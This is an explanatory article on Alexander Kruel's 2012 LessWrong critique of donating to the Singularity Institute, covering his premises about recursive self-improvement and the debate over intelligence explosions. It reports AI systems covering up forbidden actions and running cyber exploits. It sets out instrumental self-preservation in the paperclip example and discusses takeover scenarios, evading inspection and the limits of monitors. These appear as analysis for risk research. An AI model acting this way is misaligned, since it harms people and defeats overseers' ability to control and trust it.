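# Alexander Kruel's "Risks from AI and Charitable Giving" and the case against donating to the Singularity Institute

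## The post, its author and the institute it questioned

Alexander Kruel posted the essay *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* on 13 March 2012 on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss human reasoning and the future of artificial intelligence. Kruel, who wrote there as XiXiDu, asked whether a person who wants to do as much good as possible with a donation should give it to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI). He concluded that they probably should not, because the case for giving depends on at least nine uncertain premises that must all be true.

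SIAI was a small American charity co-founded in 2000 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The "singularity" in its old name is the point at which machines overtake people in intelligence and the future becomes hard to foresee. The institute was concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Such an AI might improve its own design, then use its new abilities to improve it further, a process known as recursive self-improvement. If this happened fast enough, the AI would soon far exceed human ability. LessWrong members called that an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM". SIAI's staff feared an AI this powerful whose goals clashed with human interests. They wanted to work out beforehand how to build "Friendly AI", whose goals would reliably agree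 with those interests.

Donations to SIAI mostly paid for research and meetings. The institute ran a visiting fellows programme, commissioned papers and held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Commenters discussed some of its spending under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique that Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell posted in May 2012. One mentioned money for the AGI research of Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, and rent on apartments in downtown Berkeley for the fellows. Another thought SIAI was going through a change that takes many charities years, from a "tax-deductible band of conspirators" to an organisation with professional staff.

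Yudkowsky, SIAI's co-founder, had started LessWrong, and the site grew out of his writing. His long series of essays on reasoning and AI, the Sequences, was the closest thing it had to required reading. A good number of SIAI's donors posted there, so Kruel was making his case to the institute's supporters.

He also shared their method of making decisions, which was based on expected utility. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. When human extinction is one of the outcomes, even a modest probability produces a very large total. But a tiny probability of an enormous payoff can also dominate the sum, so a mugger who promised enough could persuade you to hand over your wallet. LessWrong members call this problem Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky himself had written that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality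 than pay such a mugger. In the comments under his post, Kruel quoted this remark as the best description of how he felt about the case for SIAI.

### The argument Kruel was answering

The essay began as a reply. A LessWrong user called utilitymonster had noted a common complaint about SIAI's "Big Scary Idea", the claim that AGI leads to catastrophe by default. Critics said that nobody had argued for it as clearly as the philosopher David Chalmers had argued for the singularity. In *What is the best compact formalization of the argument for AI risk* (2012), utilitymonster therefore wrote the argument out line by line and asked which line looked weakest. In paraphrase:

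1. At some point the most powerful AI will jump very quickly from a harmless level to superintelligence (a "fast takeoff").
2. This AI will maximise a goal function, that is, a fixed measure of success.
3. Given 1 and 2, it will have a decisive advantage unless people use adequate controls.
4. People will not use adequate controls.
5. So the AI will have a decisive advantage.
6. An AI with a decisive advantage will ruin civilisation unless its goals stably align with ours.
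7. Its goals will not align with ours unless the first team to build it makes adequate preparations.
8. So without those preparations, ruin follows shortly after the takeoff.
9. The first team will fail to make them.
10. So civilisation will be ruined shortly after the takeoff.

Lines 5, 8 and 10 are conclusions, which leaves seven premises. Readers disagreed about which lines were doubtful. One felt least sure of 1, 2 and 4. Another asked where line 6 came from. A third thought a fast takeoff was not inevitable, since a sufficiently unified society could develop AI as slowly as it liked. The most pessimistic commenter argued from the state of software development and was surest of 4 and 9. This person wrote that getting a Friendly AI right at the first attempt would be harder than writing the first autopilot ever and riding in the plane on its first run, including takeoff and landing.

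The argument doesn't mention SIAI or money. If line 9 is true and the first team will fail whatever anyone does, a donation is wasted. A fundraiser needs the failure in line 9 to be likely but avoidable, and needs a reason to think SIAI can help avoid it. Kruel spent the second half of his essay on this gap between the argument and the case for donating. He had announced in utilitymonster's thread that he was listing everything that must hold for SIAI to be a donor's best choice. Someone immediately warned him that people often gerrymander such estimates by treating the terms as wholly independent or wholly dependent without saying why.

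### The nine premises

Kruel's thesis uses a piece of LessWrong vocabulary. A conjunctive argument reaches its conclusion only if all of its premises are true, while a disjunctive argument goes through if any one of several routes is open. Supporters of SIAI tended to think of AI risk as disjunctive, with many ways for things to go wrong. Kruel called the case for it "strongly conjunctive" and added that, without a concrete understanding of AGI, any abstract analysis would be shaky. These are his premises, lightly shortened:

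- **P1:** Fast, and therefore dangerous, recursive self-improvement is logically possible.
- **P1.b:** Running a simple algorithm fast is enough to outsmart and overpower humanity.
- **P2:** Fast recursive self-improvement is physically possible.
- **P3:** Fast recursive self-improvement is economically feasible.
- **P3.b:** An AGI can create or acquire the resources, technologies or support from civilisation that it needs.
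- **P4:** Dangerous recursive self-improvement is the default outcome of creating AGI.
- **P5:** People will develop AGI quickly.
- **P6:** SIAI can solve the problem of Friendly AI.
- **P7:** SIAI does not increase the risks from AI.
- **P8:** SIAI does not increase "negative utility", for instance by helping to bring about an almost-friendly AI that makes life a lasting misery.
- **P9:** It makes sense to support SIAI at this time.

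Kruel used P(FOOM) for the probability that P1 to P5 are all true, and P(CHARITY) for the probability that P6 to P9 are all true if the first five are. He didn't estimate the probability of any of the nine, so the essay gives no final figure. His argument relies instead on showing how many separate claims a donor has to believe.

The nine premises cover utilitymonster's list unevenly. P1, P2, P3 and P5 all concern line 1, the fast takeoff. P3.b and P4 touch on controls and goals, in lines 2 to 4 and 6. A reader who accepts a fast takeoff has therefore already granted much of Kruel's first half. Most of Kruel's doubts don't address the concerns of a reader who thinks a slow takeoff would also be dangerous.

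Kruel's practical conclusion was milder than the essay's tone. Asked in the comments under *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* whether he was telling people not to bother with the risk, he said no. If he could distribute the world's resources, he would give some to researchers on existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity), including SIAI, but if he could support only one cause, he would choose a different one.

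### From donor to critic

Kruel had been questioning SIAI's supporters since August 2010, when he posted *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?* while donating to the institute himself. He said he could follow much of the reasoning on LessWrong but could not tell whether it had any foundation. It seemed to him to be a set of estimates that supported one another, which in German he would call a castle in the air. He asked what data lay behind the probabilities, and why no third party had examined the claims when people were already donating considerable sums. He also asked why others who knew the subject, such as the economist Robin Hanson, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, were not giving SIAI everything they had.

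The post had drawn more than 500 comments by the following January. A donor called Rain thought SIAI would very probably fail, but defended giving to it because Rain knew of nobody else working directly on smarter-than-human intelligence without a commercial motive. This reason for giving holds even if the estimate for what became P6 is low, provided the stakes are high enough and nobody else is doing the work. Kruel answered that the lack of alternatives might be a reason to found a competitor.

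Yudkowsky replied too, with some impatience. He said a donor should simply discount each cause by the probability that its claims are true, then give everything to the one with the highest expected utility per extra dollar. He also objected to Kruel's main example of overconfidence, the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which holds that every possible outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. The Sequences defended that view at length, and Yudkowsky asked whether Kruel had read the defence before calling it shaky. When another commenter restated the demand for evidence, Yudkowsky asked, "What kind of evidence would you want aside from a demonstrated Singularity?" Kruel asked in return what observation could ever make SIAI's staff less confident in their prediction that badly made AI would probably wipe people out.

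A commenter in the same thread raised the objection that Kruel later built on. The commenter said Yudkowsky's conclusions depended on long chains of reasoning, and asked whether each link was certain enough to make the conclusions nearly certain. Yudkowsky denied that the chains were long, saying that the positive case was short and the length came from rebutting bad counterarguments. He argued that most possible artificial minds would not run at human speed and most would not be friendly, so one should expect a fast, unfriendly mind unless something intervenes. Someone replied that most possible minds might be neither friendly nor unfriendly.

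Yudkowsky's short version is more neat than secure, because it describes a mind picked at random from all possible minds, and engineers do not pick at random. How much their choices limit the possibilities depends on how people build AI, and counting possible minds cannot answer that. Kruel returned to this question in P4.

In January 2011 Kruel added a note to the post calling it outdated and saying he could do much better, though he left its conclusions unchanged. He published two more pieces in November 2011, "Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk" and "Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?", and the March 2012 essay lists both as further reading. By August 2012 he had written enough to need an index, titled "SIAI/lesswrong Critiques: Index".

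### Asking the researchers

Kruel also went looking for the outside opinion he had found missing. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates his published interviews from 2011 to 2013. He emailed academics, explained that he was neither a journalist nor attached to a university, and asked to publish their answers. The final version of the questions asked:

- by what year AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming
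- how much harder it would then be to build something substantially better
- whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform humans at academic research
- how likely such an AI was to modify itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, within days or within five years
- how important it was to study the risks before trying to build one
- how likely human extinction was within 100 years, given a self-modifying AI that nobody had proved safe

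LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists 36 respondents. They include Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; Jürgen Schmidhuber, known for his work on neural networks and self-improving programs; and Michael Littman, who studies reinforcement learning (training by reward). The list also includes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the statistician Larry Wasserman and the historian Richard Carrier.

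The four computer scientists who answered an early version of the questions in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2* disagreed more widely than the respondents in any other round. Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, replaced "human-level" with the ability to do around 80% of human jobs as well as people or better. He put the chance of AI reaching that level by 2050 at 50%. He put the chance of it then becoming superhuman at 5% within hours, 50% within days and 90% within five years. Peter Bentley of University College London wrote of the same step, "It won't happen", and called the question rather silly. David Plaisted of the University of North Carolina considered it a far-out possibility, since robots would have to build or modify hardware. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in knowledge representation, thought the chances were good.

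The four were much closer together on extinction. Nilsson put the chance at 0.01% during this century, Levesque said it was "low", Plaisted expected people to take safeguards, and Bentley thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. Elsewhere in the series, Abram Demski, who later worked at MIRI, multiplied rough factors for one narrow scenario and got 0.0045%. Legg was far more worried. When asked about extinction soon after human-level AI, he said maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. His date for human-level AI was also early. TIME reports that he gave it a 50% chance by 2028 in his 2011 interview.

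Nilsson thought superintelligence was almost certain to follow human-level AI within five years, yet he saw almost no danger, and several LessWrong readers found these answers hard to reconcile. One suggested that he had in mind machines built to do jobs, which would fill orders for paperclips rather than try to make as many as possible. Whatever he meant, his answers are awkward for Kruel, because Nilsson was ready to believe in very fast self-improvement, which Kruel questions under P1 to P3, and disagreed with SIAI about whether it would end badly.

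These answers are not a measure of what AI researchers as a whole believed. By March 2012 Kruel had written to more than 400 researchers and computer scientists, so fewer than one in ten of the people he approached can be on the list. Minsky, the first he tried, never replied. According to Kruel, many of those who did reply told him that his fears came from a lack of knowledge and that he should return when he could ask intelligent questions. Such replies gave him little to publish, so the collection probably overrepresents researchers who thought the subject worth their time. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic research institute IIIM, recommends Kruel's interview with Kristinn Thórisson and John Laird as a way to dispel misconceptions about AI.

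Some on LessWrong thought the letters did harm. Paul Christiano, who later became a leading researcher on AI safety, commented under the second round that loaded questions would make the typical researcher less receptive to serious arguments about risk, and advised Kruel to condense four of them. Others pointed out that "human-level intelligence" made the experts think of science-fiction robots, which they then dismissed. The comments did harm too. After reading them, one interviewee remarked, "You asked, I answered, they think I'm an idiot".

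Kruel defended himself on a LessWrong discussion page, saying he had twice asked the community to refine the questions and had changed them both times. The final wording partly supports him. It replaces "human-level intelligence" with science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and drops an odd stipulation about a 100 GB internet connection. However, Nilsson, Bentley, Plaisted and Levesque answered the early version, and nobody knows how many researchers that version put off.

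In the essay's abstract, Kruel dismisses the case for SIAI as "highly specific, conjunctive, non-evidence-backed speculations on possible bad outcomes". He told commenters that he had copied this phrase from an email by someone who knew far more about the subject than he did.

### How LessWrong received the essay

Reactions to *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* varied widely. One reader called it fantastic, said it "sets a new standard" for scepticism about SIAI, and advised Kruel not to alter it much because it might become a reference point. Another called it "a pile of false analogies" that ignored the best opposing arguments, and found this ironic in an essay whose epigraph is advice to repair an opponent's case before attacking it. Several people asked whether Kruel had read the Sequences, and he guessed that he had read about thirty of the posts. Much of the thread was about his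 analogy of modern scientists sent back to fight the Roman Empire, and by the next day LessWrong had a separate discussion titled "How would you take over Rome?" The more damaging criticism was that some premises in Kruel's list implied others and some were unnecessary.

In that thread, Kruel described his own opinion as "highly volatile". He wrote that he had at times thought SIAI the best choice for a donor and might change his mind again. In 2014 he removed many of his posts about the institute from his personal blog, edited others, and added a note regretting their one-sided use of quotations. He said he would stop adding anything negative to discussions of MIRI, but would still link to professional critiques by third parties, such as a GiveWell evaluation if one appeared.

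## Premises one to five: could an AI improve itself fast enough to overpower humanity?

More than half of *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving* concerns the intelligence explosion, and most of that discussion is about P1. Kruel took much of this material from his November 2011 post, *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, which gives some of the arguments in more detail.

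### P1 and P2: does intelligence pay for its own improvement?

Kruel opens P1 with Fermat's Last Theorem, a short statement about whole numbers that took mathematicians almost four hundred years to prove. He doubts that a machine could "magically" make itself smart enough to prove such theorems, let alone many that no human could. His underlying argument is about diminishing returns. In the 2011 post he compared intelligence to a searchlight for discoveries nobody yet knows to look for. Greater intelligence would lead to an intelligence explosion only if the searchlight's reach grew faster than the gaps between discoveries, and Kruel saw no reason to assume that. If each gain in intelligence also requires more computing than the last, an AI might do better to pursue its goals with the intelligence it already has.

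A commenter under that post made the worry more precise. Designing circuits and managing a computer's memory both involve problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. If no such method exists, an AI redesigning its own hardware and software might soon run out of easy improvements. But the commenter also noted that these results describe the hardest cases, and the cases engineers meet may be much easier.

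The philosopher David Thorstad has since made a more careful version of Kruel's case in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues that discoveries get harder to make, as fishing does once the easy fish in a pond have been caught. His best example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 research on chips became eighteen times less productive, and the doubling continued only because companies put far more money and labour into it. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same decline, because the problems get harder whoever works on them. He also warns against assuming that fast growth will continue, citing a model from 1960 in which the world's population reached infinity in 2026.

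The commenter who accused Kruel of ignoring the best opposing arguments was thinking mainly of David Chalmers, who argued that more intelligent designers always build proportionately more intelligent systems. As evidence, Chalmers compared Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who does not. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the first years of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas.

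Diminishing returns don't settle the matter, though, because a better AI also supplies more research labour. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, shows how economists model the two effects together. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), A stands for an AI's efficiency, C for the computing power available and L for the total research labour, so that L = C × A. The rate of improvement is then

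dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Here δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and falls when researchers duplicate one another's work, while β rises as ideas get harder to find. With computing power held constant, growth is exponential if λ equals β. If λ is larger, A reaches infinity in finite time, and if β is larger, growth is slower than exponential. Kruel's searchlight illustrates the last case. He gave no reason to think this case is the true one, but his opponents in the thread had no measurements of λ or β either.

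The paper's main addition is the "generation time", the time an AI needs to produce a better successor that can itself start work. In an old toy model by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real generation times cannot keep shrinking like this, because training a model takes months and designing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades. If generation time has a minimum, growth can still be extremely fast, but it cannot become infinite by any date. On this account, growth would probably accelerate while machines take over the work, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and then plateau.

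That weakens the case for the most extreme versions of FOOM but gives little reassurance about milder ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that if automation merely made AI research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's progress. Thorstad argues against a sustained explosion that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Kruel's premise requires only self-improvement that is "fast, and therefore dangerous", so P1 could still be true even if Thorstad is right about the explosion.

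One of Thorstad's arguments also depends on the choice of scale. He observes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in chess ratings. But a chess rating is the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

Kruel gives P2, on physical possibility, two sentences, saying that the best theories of intelligence are too abstract to reveal much about real machines. His example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learner with unlimited computing power, and his doubt about it was reasonable. Fourteen years later, there is more direct evidence. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents completed an estimated 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*,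 reports that agents were far better at monitoring training runs than at writing the complex code that runs finished models, where they failed 75% of the time. OpenAI says people are still central to the work.

AI now does part of the work of improving AI, which was speculation when Kruel wrote. Whether AI can improve itself quickly without people is still an open question, and the uneven results fit Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth doesn't change, the whole process is only ten times faster. But as the previous paragraphs suggest, a tenfold speedup might be enough to worry about.

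### Two further doubts: fixed goals and lone minds

Kruel also doubted P1 because he thought an AI with settled goals would want to know that its improved successor would keep them. If the AI could not prove this, he argued, improving itself would be irrational or impossible. The commenter gwern asked why he had ignored Gödel machines, a design by Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Kruel replied that he lacked the mathematics to review Schmidhuber's work.

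In practice, AI developers use old models to help train new ones without any proof that the old models' goals will carry over. An AI that cared about its goals might object, but developers don't need its consent to continue. Kruel's doubt is therefore a better argument that self-improvement would be unsafe than that it would not happen.

He also thought that discovery needs a whole society of minds, because scientists often find important things while pursuing something else. Kruel's examples include Benoît Mandelbrot's fractals, which film-makers later used to generate landscapes, and an imaginary programme for treating rare diseases in kittens. A single AI with one simple goal, he argued, would never pursue such a programme, and would "simply lack the creativity" to explore as widely as people do.

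gwern found this absurd. Simple chess and Go programs already produced fascinating moves, and genetic algorithms, which copy and mutate designs and keep the best, had come up with solutions no engineer would think of. One had evolved a circuit containing parts that were not connected to anything, yet the circuit failed without them. Kruel answered that he had never denied creativity to simple algorithms; he doubted only that one goal-driven AI could match the creativity of a civilisation. That is a more defensible claim than the one in the essay, and gwern promptly quoted the essay's wording back at him.

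In the 2011 post, Kruel asked why nobody had seen a learning algorithm teach itself chess from nothing but the rules. A later commenter replied that this had now happened, if playing against itself counts as teaching itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero did it in 2017. That result answers Kruel's example but not his broader point that most of the world gives slow feedback. Chess is unusual because a program can play millions of games inside a computer and learn immediately who won each one.

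Mathematics, the source of Kruel's opening example, is also a field where anyone with the training can check a proof on paper, without a laboratory or factory. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The result counts against Kruel's scepticism about machines and proofs, but it is weaker evidence about fields where someone has to run an experiment and wait.

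### P1.b: a hundred experts in ancient Rome

Even an AI with superb ideas would have to act on them. To show how hard this is, Kruel imagined sending a hundred leading scientists and military strategists with machine guns back in time to defeat the Roman Empire. The experts stand for the AI's starting resources, the guns for its computer, and Rome for present-day society. Kruel thought the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition, since they would know how to make more but lack the industry to do it.

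One commenter replied with the example of the 530 Spanish conquistadors who brought down the Aztecs. Kruel objected that the Spaniards had local allies and that most other Mesoamerican cultures held out for over a century. The commenter admitted that the reply was unfair, but asked whether anyone would take comfort from a history book in which machines needed 170 years to kill the last human holdouts. The commenter added that a single Spaniard infected with smallpox might be a better comparison.

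Another user, Bugmaster, put Kruel's side more strongly than Kruel had. Bugmaster argued that building a tank takes steel, rubber, refined oil and electronics, and that a large part of the population has to know how to produce them. You could enslave a whole continent of Aztecs or Romans and still be unable to make a computer chip. Bugmaster thought that with patience and a lot of luck, you might get something going within a century or so. Someone suggested that a fast artificial mind could do centuries of thinking in a short time. But a further reply pointed out that the century would be spent on mining, building and training, which faster thinking hardly shortens.

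This is a good objection to any plan that needs new industries. It is weaker against a plan that uses existing ones, because, as gwern observed, modern civilisation, unlike a Roman chip factory, already "exists and is there for the taking". Yvain, who opened the follow-up discussion on how to conquer Rome, also argued that a technological society gives a clever attacker far more to work with than Rome did, such as nuclear launch systems to hack. Yvain added that modern people know more than the Romans did but are not much more intelligent, whereas the AI would be much more intelligent than humans.

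Yvain's contestants had to imagine arriving alone in AD 1 with all the knowledge of 2012. Many planned to make a fortune from penicillin, spirits or better farming, find powerful friends and rise from there. Their plans relied on Roman society instead of replacing it, and Yvain thought an AI would rely on ours in roughly the same way. The plans also tended to take years, and sceptics noted that a good idea is often useless until the right materials are available, as steam engines need strong metal.

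Kruel complained that nobody would explain how an AI would take over, and that without details it was all magic. gwern answered that people had proposed dozens of scenarios and that no critic would accept one until it had happened. That was unfair to at least one critic, who looked out for cars when crossing the road but not for meteorites, and wanted to know which kind of risk AI was.

There is now some evidence for Yvain's point about technological societies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists cyber exploits against real people and systems among the recent misbehaviour of Claude and other AIs. An AI can evidently do harm through existing networks without building anything first. Overpowering humanity would be far harder, and these incidents don't show that an AI could do it. Yvain's other point, about the gap in raw intelligence, depends on P1 because it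 assumes that intelligence far above the human level is possible.

### P3 and P3.b: money, factories and secrets

Under P3, Kruel distinguished what is physically possible from what anyone can afford. He gave the example of antimatter, half a gram of which would match the Hiroshima bomb but, according to the website of the physics laboratory CERN, would take two billion years to produce. Explosive self-improvement, he argued, might also be possible but far too expensive.

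At least the early stages are evidently not that expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, which the company presumably would not tolerate if it thought the money was wasted. But a firm can profit from the first few improvements and still find the later ones ruinous. Kruel's comparison is a warning about the later ones, so present spending does not refute it.

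Under P3.b, Kruel argued that an AI needs chips to become more intelligent and has to get them with the intelligence it already has. In the 2011 post he imagined it buying shares in chip manufacturers and manipulating their staff, all without its makers noticing. Only advanced nanotechnology, machines able to assemble almost anything from molecules, would free it from human industry. Kruel conceded in the thread that an AI with such machines could take over the world, and that if the technology came first, his essay would be obsolete. An AI might try to invent the machines itself and persuade somebody to build them, but he had already argued in 2011 that the manufacturers would ask questions and grow suspicious.

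An AI now seems less likely to need to trick anyone. Companies are giving their models computing power and using them to develop better models because they want the results. This answers much of Kruel's question about how a weak AI could gather the means to become a strong one. People also still control the supply, and could cut it off if they saw something alarming.

Kruel was sure that an AI's makers would detect any deception. He argued that an AI must understand its own workings and predict what an improved version would do in order to improve itself, and that its makers could use the same methods to predict the AI. "Lying is no option if your algorithms are open to inspection," he wrote.

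gwern called this naive. A programmer can read every line of a chess program and still be unable to foresee its next move, because there may be no quicker way to find out than to run it. Nor does malicious code have to look malicious. In the Underhanded C Contest, programmers compete to write harmful code that seems innocent to a careful reader. Kruel replied that a plan for world domination involves a great many actions as well as code, and that people would notice the actions. gwern agreed, but feared that they might notice too late.

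Other commenters argued over whether programmers would make an AI easy to debug or would write it in a last-minute rush, as they do with most software. Both sides assumed that someone could look up the AI's goals in the software. Today's leading models are neural networks, which contain huge numbers of numerical settings adjusted by training. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those settings do.

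Later developments have undercut Kruel's confidence there. Lindsey leads that work at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how the company's models work. Over the past year it has moved towards research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Smith and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Some developers also read the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Lindsey also reports that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

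So an AI can plainly lie, though people did catch these attempts. Anthropic has monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, which Lindsey's team considers promising but too unreliable to be the main defence. Kruel's dilemma also fails because an AI can help train a better successor by running experiments and keeping what works, without understanding itself any better than its makers understand it.

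### P4: would the AI know when to stop?

Even if an AI could get past all these obstacles, Kruel did not see why it would want to. SIAI's supporters often imagined an AI told to make paperclips that turned the whole planet into them. For this to happen, he wrote, its designers would have to be brilliant enough to build something capable of conquering the universe, yet forget to set limits on time, space and energy. He accepted that an AI wouldn't care about people unless it was made to, but he thought the same was true of haste, efficiency and its own survival. An AI without those concerns could make paperclips slowly, or wait for some to form by chance.

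Kruel gave the example of Apple building a machine to answer questions. The company would want good answers, perhaps 2–3% short of the best possible, within a reasonable time. It would not want a machine that consumed the universe to make doubly sure that 1 + 1 = 2.

This usefully corrects the assumption that every goal is unlimited, but the part about survival is weaker. An AI built to make paperclips has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it can't make paperclips once it is off. If an AI plans ahead, almost any lasting goal gives it some reason to stay running and gather resources. Kruel anticipated this objection and replied that designers could specify a goal that applies only until someone turns the machine off, which is perhaps true if they write the goal themselves.

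With neural networks they mostly don't. Developers reward or correct a model's behaviour and hope that it learns what they meant, and the attempted cover-ups that Lindsey describes show that forbidding something doesn't guarantee a model won't do it. So Apple would give sensible instructions, but its AI wouldn't necessarily follow them. But none of those incidents resembles a limitless drive to expand. They weaken Kruel's assumption that sensible designers will get sensible limits, but don't settle whether an AI would improve itself dangerously by default.

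### P5: all at once or step by step?

Kruel's last premise about the technology is that people will develop AGI quickly. He saw no evidence for a single principle that, once discovered, would let someone grow a superhuman intelligence overnight. He expected specialised programs to improve slowly, which would give people time to learn from small mistakes.

So far Kruel looks largely right that progress would be gradual. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of task in seven months and still fail at much of the work. But Kruel pairs "gradual" with "controllable", and progress can be gradual without being controllable. If AI research speeds up, each new model may be a larger jump from the last, with less time in between to learn from what went wrong. Steady progress so far also doesn't show that progress will stay steady. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that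 growth over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a later explosion, unless one already knows the form of the growth equation.

A friendly commenter thought Kruel had focused too much on self-improvement. Yudkowsky had described other routes to a fast takeoff. A few crucial changes might make an AI enormously more capable, much as small genetic changes seem to have separated humans from chimpanzees. An AI might run on processors so much faster than neurons that it could follow far longer chains of reasoning. Or the first AGI might have enough spare hardware available to grow a bigger brain or create a society of copies of itself.

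Kruel doubted that the genetic changes were small, since he put them at 40 to 45 million letters of DNA. He also doubted that anything stood above humans as humans stand above chimpanzees. People with pen, paper and good software can already follow long chains of reasoning, so he was not convinced that an AI could solve kinds of problems that they can't. Someone objected that everybody has access to pen and paper, yet differences in intelligence still greatly affect how well people do their jobs. Kruel wondered whether this effect levels off. He asked if Marilyn vos Savant, famous for her very high IQ, would be more likely to take over the world than somebody with an IQ of 115, and was told that she would.

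None of this addresses the possibility that an AI could become more capable by running many copies of itself. An AI no more intelligent than a good researcher could still be copied a million times if the hardware existed, and the copies could work on different problems. Together they would come close to the varied society of minds that Kruel thought discovery required.

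## How the premises combine into a probability

Halfway through *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel joined his premises about the technology in one line:

P(FOOM) = P(P1∧P2∧P3∧P4∧P5)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is the probability that all five premises are true. This probability can't exceed that of the least likely premise, because every future in which all five hold is also one in which that premise holds. If you give P4 a 10% chance, the chance that all five are true is at most 10%, however sure you are of the rest.

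### Mary goes shopping

Kruel had worked out this way of thinking in his November 2011 post, *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?* The post quoted a draft by Luke Muehlhauser of SIAI, who compared an intelligence explosion to the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, which can come about in many different ways. Muehlhauser cited psychological research suggesting that people underestimate the probability of such events.

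Kruel answered with the example of Mary, who may or may not buy something at the supermarket. She will go if she is hungry, thirsty or in need of a new coffee machine. Because any one of these reasons is enough, the trip sounds likely. But she also needs money, and the supermarket has to be open. Kruel added that he didn't even know whether Mary was a human or a dog.

Kruel argued that SIAI's supporters could describe many ways for an AGI to turn out badly, but that every one assumed an AGI would exist and would improve itself explosively. The point is sound, and it can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Ten independent routes to disaster with a 10% chance each give a total probability of about 65%. If those figures assume an intelligence explosion, and the explosion has only a 20% chance, the total falls to 13%.

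AI risk is not necessarily conjunctive. One commenter called the choice between "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" a false dichotomy, since logicians can rewrite any such claim in either form. For example, "Mary has money, and is hungry or thirsty" means the same as "Mary has money and is hungry, or has money and is thirsty". Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, whom Kruel quoted in support, had remarked that anyone can rephrase a prediction to sound like a long string of conjunctions.

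Kruel also claimed that defining "explosive recursive self-improvement" precisely would reveal more and more statements that must all be true. This is less convincing. Mary's trip to the supermarket doesn't become less likely because "supermarket" has a long definition. A trip in which she arrives at three o'clock by bicycle is less likely, but to find the probability that she goes at all, one would have to add back the probabilities of all the other times and vehicles.

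A conjunction can still be probable. One reader spent ten minutes listing what AI risk required and gave each of the first three conditions a probability of at least 0.98. Even if the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is at least 0.94. The reader also told Kruel he had shown only that the scenario could be conjunctive, and now had to say what the conjuncts were. Kruel in effect attempted this in his March 2012 essay.

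### What was wrong with the formula

A commenter under the essay called Kruel's formula wrong because the premises aren't independent, and offered this instead:

P(P1) × P(P2|P1) × P(P3|P1∧P2) × P(P4|P1∧P2∧P3) × P(P5|P1∧P2∧P3∧P4)

The vertical bar means "given", so the second term is the probability of P2 in a world where P1 is true. This expansion, called the chain rule, and Kruel's formula are both correct ways of writing the same number, and neither assumes that the premises are independent. It would be a mistake to estimate each premise on its own and multiply the results. Kruel never did that, because he gave no estimates, but he came close to encouraging it when he told gwern that each premise introduced "an additional probability penalty".

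Some of the premises don't lower the combined probability, because other premises imply them. Anything economically feasible is physically possible, and anything physically possible is logically possible, so P3 implies P2 and P2 implies P1. Suppose a reader gives P1 a probability of 0.8, P2 0.6 and P3 0.5. The probability that all three are true is 0.5, because P1 and P2 are true whenever P3 is. Multiplying the three numbers would wrongly give 0.24. The chain rule also gives 0.5, since the probability of P2 given P1 is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, the probability of P3 given both is 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83, and 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5.

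Kruel replied that P2 does not imply P3. He had wanted to show that an explosion is less likely than its logical or physical possibility suggests. This is a fair reason to discuss the premises separately, and in the example the upper bound on the probability of FOOM does fall from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.5 across the three premises. But it does not justify counting the earlier doubts again at each step.

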